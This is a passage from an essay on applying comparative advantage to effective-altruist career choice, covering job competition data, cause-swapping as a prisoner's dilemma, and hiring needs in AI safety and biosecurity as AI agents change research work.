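The database specialists were misusing the theory, as a commenter showed with an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James could mow his lawn in two hours, or spend them filming an advertisement for $30,000. His neighbour would need four hours to mow it, in which she could otherwise earn $50. The commenter added that James should film the advertisement even if he were the best in the world at mowing lawns and other celebrities earned just as much from advertising. He would still give up $30,000 by mowing, while his neighbour would give up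 only $50.

West's practical advice doesn't depend on this, and applying can reveal a comparative advantage. One commenter, a software engineer, had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but kept winning small prizes in writing contests, and wondered whether to move away from engineering.

Employers can't predict performance very well either. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, cites a large analysis of hiring methods. It found that the best method, structured interviews, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. An employer may also know little about what the rejected candidates will do next, so a good hire for one organisation could still be a loss to the community.

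### The jobs available in 2025 and 2026

Applying is also slow and discouraging when there are hundreds of applicants. In the first half of 2025, Ball applied for about 25 roles, each of which attracted hundreds of people and one more than 1,200. A commenter with three doctorates had applied for almost 50 positions in two years without getting one. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) questioned how the call for more people fitted with such competition. An 80,000 Hours staff member reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five hiring rounds. Competition is strong elsewhere too. CharityJob's *Recruiter Insights for April 2026* (2026) reports an average of 55 clicks on the "Apply" button per job on its site in the first quarter of that year, though not every click leads to an application.

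These numbers don't show how many applicants could do the work. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers for its *Half-year update* covering late 2025 and found that its job board was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. Even so, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers.

Jobs that employers have to advertise twice are better evidence of a shortage. In the discussion of Ball's post, a representative of a jobs service for animal advocacy said it had published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers reposted 18 per cent of those, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. Part of the difference arises because the service used scarce skills as one of its criteria for high impact. The same person agreed that there were too few high-impact roles for all the talented people who wanted them.

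Both things can be true because the vacancies and the applicants often don't match. One employer in the discussion knew of dozens or hundreds of people worth hiring as researchers, but had much more trouble finding anyone who could set a research strategy. Todd had described the same problem in 2020. He said the community had first lacked money, then talented people in general, and by then lacked specific skills and the capacity to manage people. For example, he said, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs in one hiring round, gave trials to about 12 and hired five.

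So the advice to fill gaps suited people who had the scarce skills or could realistically acquire them. For able graduates without a speciality, the same advice made jobs seem easier to get than they were. 80,000 Hours had acknowledged this risk when it explained its survey figures, and advised people to aim for these jobs only with a solid back-up plan.

The current career guide, whose new edition 80,000 Hours scheduled for May 2026, focuses on personal fit. It defines fit much as the 2018 article did, and advises readers to talk to people who do the work, try short projects, and apply for many jobs as an experiment, because employers are usually the best judges of fit. Neither its chapter on fit nor its introduction, *Why read this guide?*, mentions comparative advantage, though 80,000 Hours still lists the 2018 article as a highlight on its personal fit topic page. This advice can show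 someone which employers want them, but to find their comparative advantage they would still have to ask what the runner-up for the job would do instead.

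## Should comparative advantage decide whether someone works on AI safety?

Carlie and Dave both wanted the highest total, whichever job it came from. In practice, effective altruists often disagree about which problem matters most. Many choose AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, while others put farm animals, pandemics or poverty first. So a person may be best suited to work on a cause that someone else cares about more than they do.

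### Trading causes

Melchin's 2018 post, *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, suggests that two people should swap causes when each is better suited to the cause the other values more. Melchin calls this talent trading. For example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but thinks animal suffering is the most important problem. Bettina trained as an economist and has been a farm-animal activist, but now thinks AI is far more important. Under the trade, Allison would work on AI and Bettina on animal suffering.

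Melchin gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Allison would produce 10 units a year in AI safety or 6 for animals, and Bettina would produce 4 in AI safety or 10 for animals. If each works on the cause she believes in, Allison produces 6 units for animals and Bettina produces 4 for AI safety. If they swap, each cause gets 10. Both causes gain, so Allison and Bettina can both favor the swap without agreeing on which cause matters more.

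The difficulty is getting each of them to keep to the deal. Suppose each values a unit of her own cause ten times as much as a unit of the other's. The table shows how much good each thinks the pair would do:

| | Bettina works on animals | Bettina works on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Allison works on AI | Allison 110, Bettina 110 | Allison 14, Bettina 140 |
| Allison works on animals | Allison 160, Bettina 16 | Allison 64, Bettina 46 |

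Allison prefers to work on animals whatever Bettina does. If Bettina works on animals, Allison gets 160 by doing the same and 110 by working on AI. If Bettina works on AI, Allison gets 64 by working on animals and 14 by working on AI. Bettina likewise prefers AI whatever Allison does, so they end up with 64 and 46 when they could have had 110 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both had cooperated. Melchin suspected that effective altruists were in a similar situation, because people who expect nobody else to work outside their favourite cause won't do so either.

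Melchin hoped that a social norm would help, and wanted people who already worked outside their preferred cause to be more open about it. Formal swaps seemed impractical in most cases, and it would be easier to find a donor to compensate the cause someone was leaving. One commenter worried that the donor might stop paying, and suggested that Allison ask her AI employer for a higher salary and donate the extra herself. If her donations achieved more than 5 units for animals, then with the figures above she would prefer the AI job whatever Bettina did, and would no longer need to trust anyone.

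Without an arrangement like that, a career is a poor thing to offer in a trade because it is hard to reverse. Someone who becomes vegetarian in exchange for another person's donations to a poverty charity can eat meat again if the donations stop, but Allison can't recover the years she spent becoming an AI specialist. Another commenter therefore advised people to trade only with partners who would find it about as hard to withdraw as they would.

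Melchin had often heard that people would lack motivation for a cause they hadn't chosen, but replied that many effective altruists had already changed cause at least once. One commenter had struggled with motivation while working in public health, despite valuing it. This commenter also thought it unwise to talk yourself into convenient beliefs about which cause matters, because you need accurate beliefs for other decisions. Someone else thought this was mostly a problem for researchers, and that operations staff or software developers could do excellent work without a firm view on causes.

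Motivation matters less when the difference in fit is large. In the example, Allison's output in AI could fall by 60 per cent, and Bettina's for animals by 40 per cent, before either cause did worse than without the swap. Most real differences are probably smaller, because people's talents, values and motivations tend to go together, as Melchin conceded.

### When one cause matters much more

Some people think one cause is so important that no difference in personal fit could outweigh it. If preventing human extinction is worth vastly more than improving animal welfare, someone might do more good in a mediocre career in AI safety than in an outstanding career helping animals.

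This is a strong objection to switching alone. Allison would produce 1.67 times as much in AI, so without a promise from Bettina, she would move only if she valued a unit for animals less than 1.67 times as much as a unit for AI. Bettina's limit is 2.5. The objection doesn't count against a swap that both keep to. Even if Allison gave AI no weight, she would gain from the swap, because animals would get 10 units instead of 6. But binding swaps hardly exist, so most people face the choice alone and have to compare the gap in importance with the gap in fit.

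Fit is more likely to decide the matter when the causes are closer in importance. Greg Lewis, a qualified doctor, concluded from his research for 80,000 Hours that he could do more good outside clinical medicine. He thought his comparative advantage was probably in biorisk, the study of catastrophic biological threats, because few other researchers in the effective altruism community had medical training and work on pandemics benefits from connections with public health. In *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Lewis, then acting head of a biosecurity group at Oxford University, said that AI seemed to be the bigger risk but that effective altruists seemed to neglect biology more. His best guess was that biology should have a smaller share of the community's portfolio than AI.

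Lewis's choice is consistent with that view. A cause with a smaller share of the portfolio still needs people, and a doctor is a more obvious candidate for it than a programmer. Nobody knows what he would have achieved in AI, so his case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't prove that it worked.

The value of one more person working on a risk also depends on more than the size of the risk. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya (2025) put the existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, at 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology, largely deferring to someone else's estimates. Ajeya still thought that some generalists should probably move from AI safety to biosecurity. A commenter on *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post calling for more people to work on biological risks from AI, also recommended biosecurity to undecided, entrepreneurial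 generalists, because AI needs more specialised skills. Biosecurity also has few entry routes, partly because people in the field fear spreading dangerous information when they recruit.

*Longtermists should work on AI*, a forum post addressed to people who give great weight to the far future, argues instead that even most longtermists with a biology background should work on AI, because it needs such a wide range of skills. This is a good reason to think that a biologist could do useful work in AI. But to show that the biologist should move, the post would also have to show that they would add more there than in biosecurity, where their training is scarcer.

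### Everyone following the same advice

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, worried in *The career and the community* (2019) that giving a whole community the same recommendation could lead to "overcoordination towards a small set of options". For example, a country might become ready for a political campaign based on effective altruism after everyone who could have run it had left politics. 80,000 Hours recommended politics by 2019 but had not done so a few years earlier, and Ngo wondered what else the community was overlooking.

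In Ngo's account, this can happen even if all the written advice is correct. The people who give advice and money tend to work at effective-altruist organisations, so those jobs have high status. Each organisation wants as many applicants as possible, and together they give the impression that the jobs must be a good choice. More applicants make the jobs more selective, which makes them more prestigious. People then forget to ask whether hiring the fifth-best applicant instead of the sixth-best does more good than the fifth-best could do somewhere else.

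Ngo's worry is best understood as a complaint that people don't apply the principle of comparative advantage. Someone who did would treat a crowd of similar applicants as a reason to look elsewhere. The claim that AI safety is the most important problem is easier to pass on than advice about who should work on it. Ngo remembered expecting AI safety to be easy to get into, an impression that came mostly from other students rather than from anything 80,000 Hours had written. Ngo encouraged most people to move into the field only if they were, or might become, fascinated by AI, AI safety or building things.

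### What AI safety organisations need

80,000 Hours now gives AI far more prominence than it did when Ngo was writing. In August 2026, it listed a guide to AI ahead of its general career guide, and several AI problems ahead of factory farming, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its reviews of AI careers cover policy, advocacy, security and running organisations as well as research, so they include options for people with little technical ability.

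Many US government jobs in AI policy need less technical skill than people expect, and 80,000 Hours advises that social skills, clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. Most require US citizenship and living in or near Washington, and many require a security clearance. These conditions rule out much of the competition. An American who is an average researcher but good at politics may therefore have a comparative advantage in government, even if others in the community who can't legally take the job would do it better.

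Vacancies give a rough picture of demand. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of AI safety jobs on 80,000 Hours' board, many of which called for several skills:

| Skill | Share of postings |
|---|---|
| Research | 43% |
| Policy | 24% |
| Software engineering | 21% |
| Operations | 19% |
| Information security | 19% |
| Management | 14% |

Leadership jobs most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little in them.

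Research is the skill employers ask for most, but it also has by far the largest supply of newcomers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. A commenter thought the estimate missed dozens of organisations. People usually enter research through a fellowship, which is a temporary training post. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Even if the field was twice as large as estimated, the number of people completing fellowships in one year would roughly equal the number working in the field in 2025.

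AI safety can't easily absorb more junior researchers because it has too few people to supervise them. In late 2025, MATS, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore hire mostly people who can work alone from the start, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same preference for people who can lead work independently.

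When supervision is the bottleneck, another able junior researcher may add little, because someone else could have filled their place almost as well. A research manager creates places for more researchers. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so some people who are better at research than at management should still manage. But Zurek also thinks that AI safety rewards researchers at least as well as the people who lead organisations, which discourages researchers from switching.

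Grantmaking is a real example of the reasoning that put Dave in research. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them. Many are young, and critics complain that they lack experience. A grantmaker Zurek consulted replied that other parts of the field usually need an effective senior person even more than grantmaking does. A junior grantmaker can therefore be the right choice even if the senior person would do the job better. The grantmaker Zurek consulted had also started young, and so had a personal interest in defending the practice.

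Whether an experienced person in another field should move into AI safety depends on whether employers need someone who already understands it. Zurek reports that employers can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but want people who manage programmes or develop staff to know the field. An accountant committed to AI safety is therefore easier to replace than an equally committed programme manager, and might do as much good by staying in their current job and donating. A head of operations can have a much larger effect, since an organisation that can't fill the post may be unable to hire more researchers.

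Even so, such jobs are hard to get. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as operations, policy and law, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Employers want people with both experience and commitment to the cause, but applicants tend to have only one of the two. Courses may help outsiders who lack background knowledge. When 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should prepare, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS.

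Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations, some of which run the training programmes in question. Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, found almost no public information about policy organisations' current hiring needs. The shortage of senior people is the best-supported finding, because separate groups of employers reported it.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are also taking over some of the work these employers hire people to do. In late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that the way they worked had changed completely within three years. Teams were starting to use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to build entire software features.

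The people MATS interviewed had found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors did. Experienced engineers notice and correct an AI system's bad designs, while juniors often accept them and produce tangled code that someone has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and more people who can judge which research is worth doing, direct AI systems and deal with other people.

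Faster execution can make judgement more valuable. Suppose half of the projects a senior researcher chooses succeed, compared with a fifth of a junior's. If each can complete two projects a year, the senior has 1 success and the junior 0.4. If AI systems let each complete 20, the senior has 10 and the junior 4. The senior is still 2.5 times as productive, but the gap has grown from 0.6 successes a year to 6. For an organisation with one place to fill, and successes that simply add up, the larger gap is a much stronger reason to hold out for the senior.

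Employers' current demand may therefore mislead people who are choosing what to learn. MATS found that technical organisations most wanted "iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. But most of these organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the experiments. Demand for information security skills is even harder to predict. Zurek found that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board called for them, but was unsure how long that would last, given the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

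Human judgement may not stay scarce either. The example assumes that AI systems speed up projects without getting better at choosing them. If the systems learn to choose projects as well as the senior does, the gap disappears. MATS said it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, and two to five years is a long time to forecast when some teams' work had changed completely in the previous three.

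This makes the timing of a career change more important. Ngo advised most graduates to spend their first few years building expertise outside effective-altruist organisations, and guessed that many would be over ten times as valuable when they came back. The shortage of senior people supports that advice, but it works only if the field still needs the graduates' expertise when they return. An experienced manager or policy specialist who can start now takes less risk than a student who would need five years of training to do the same job.
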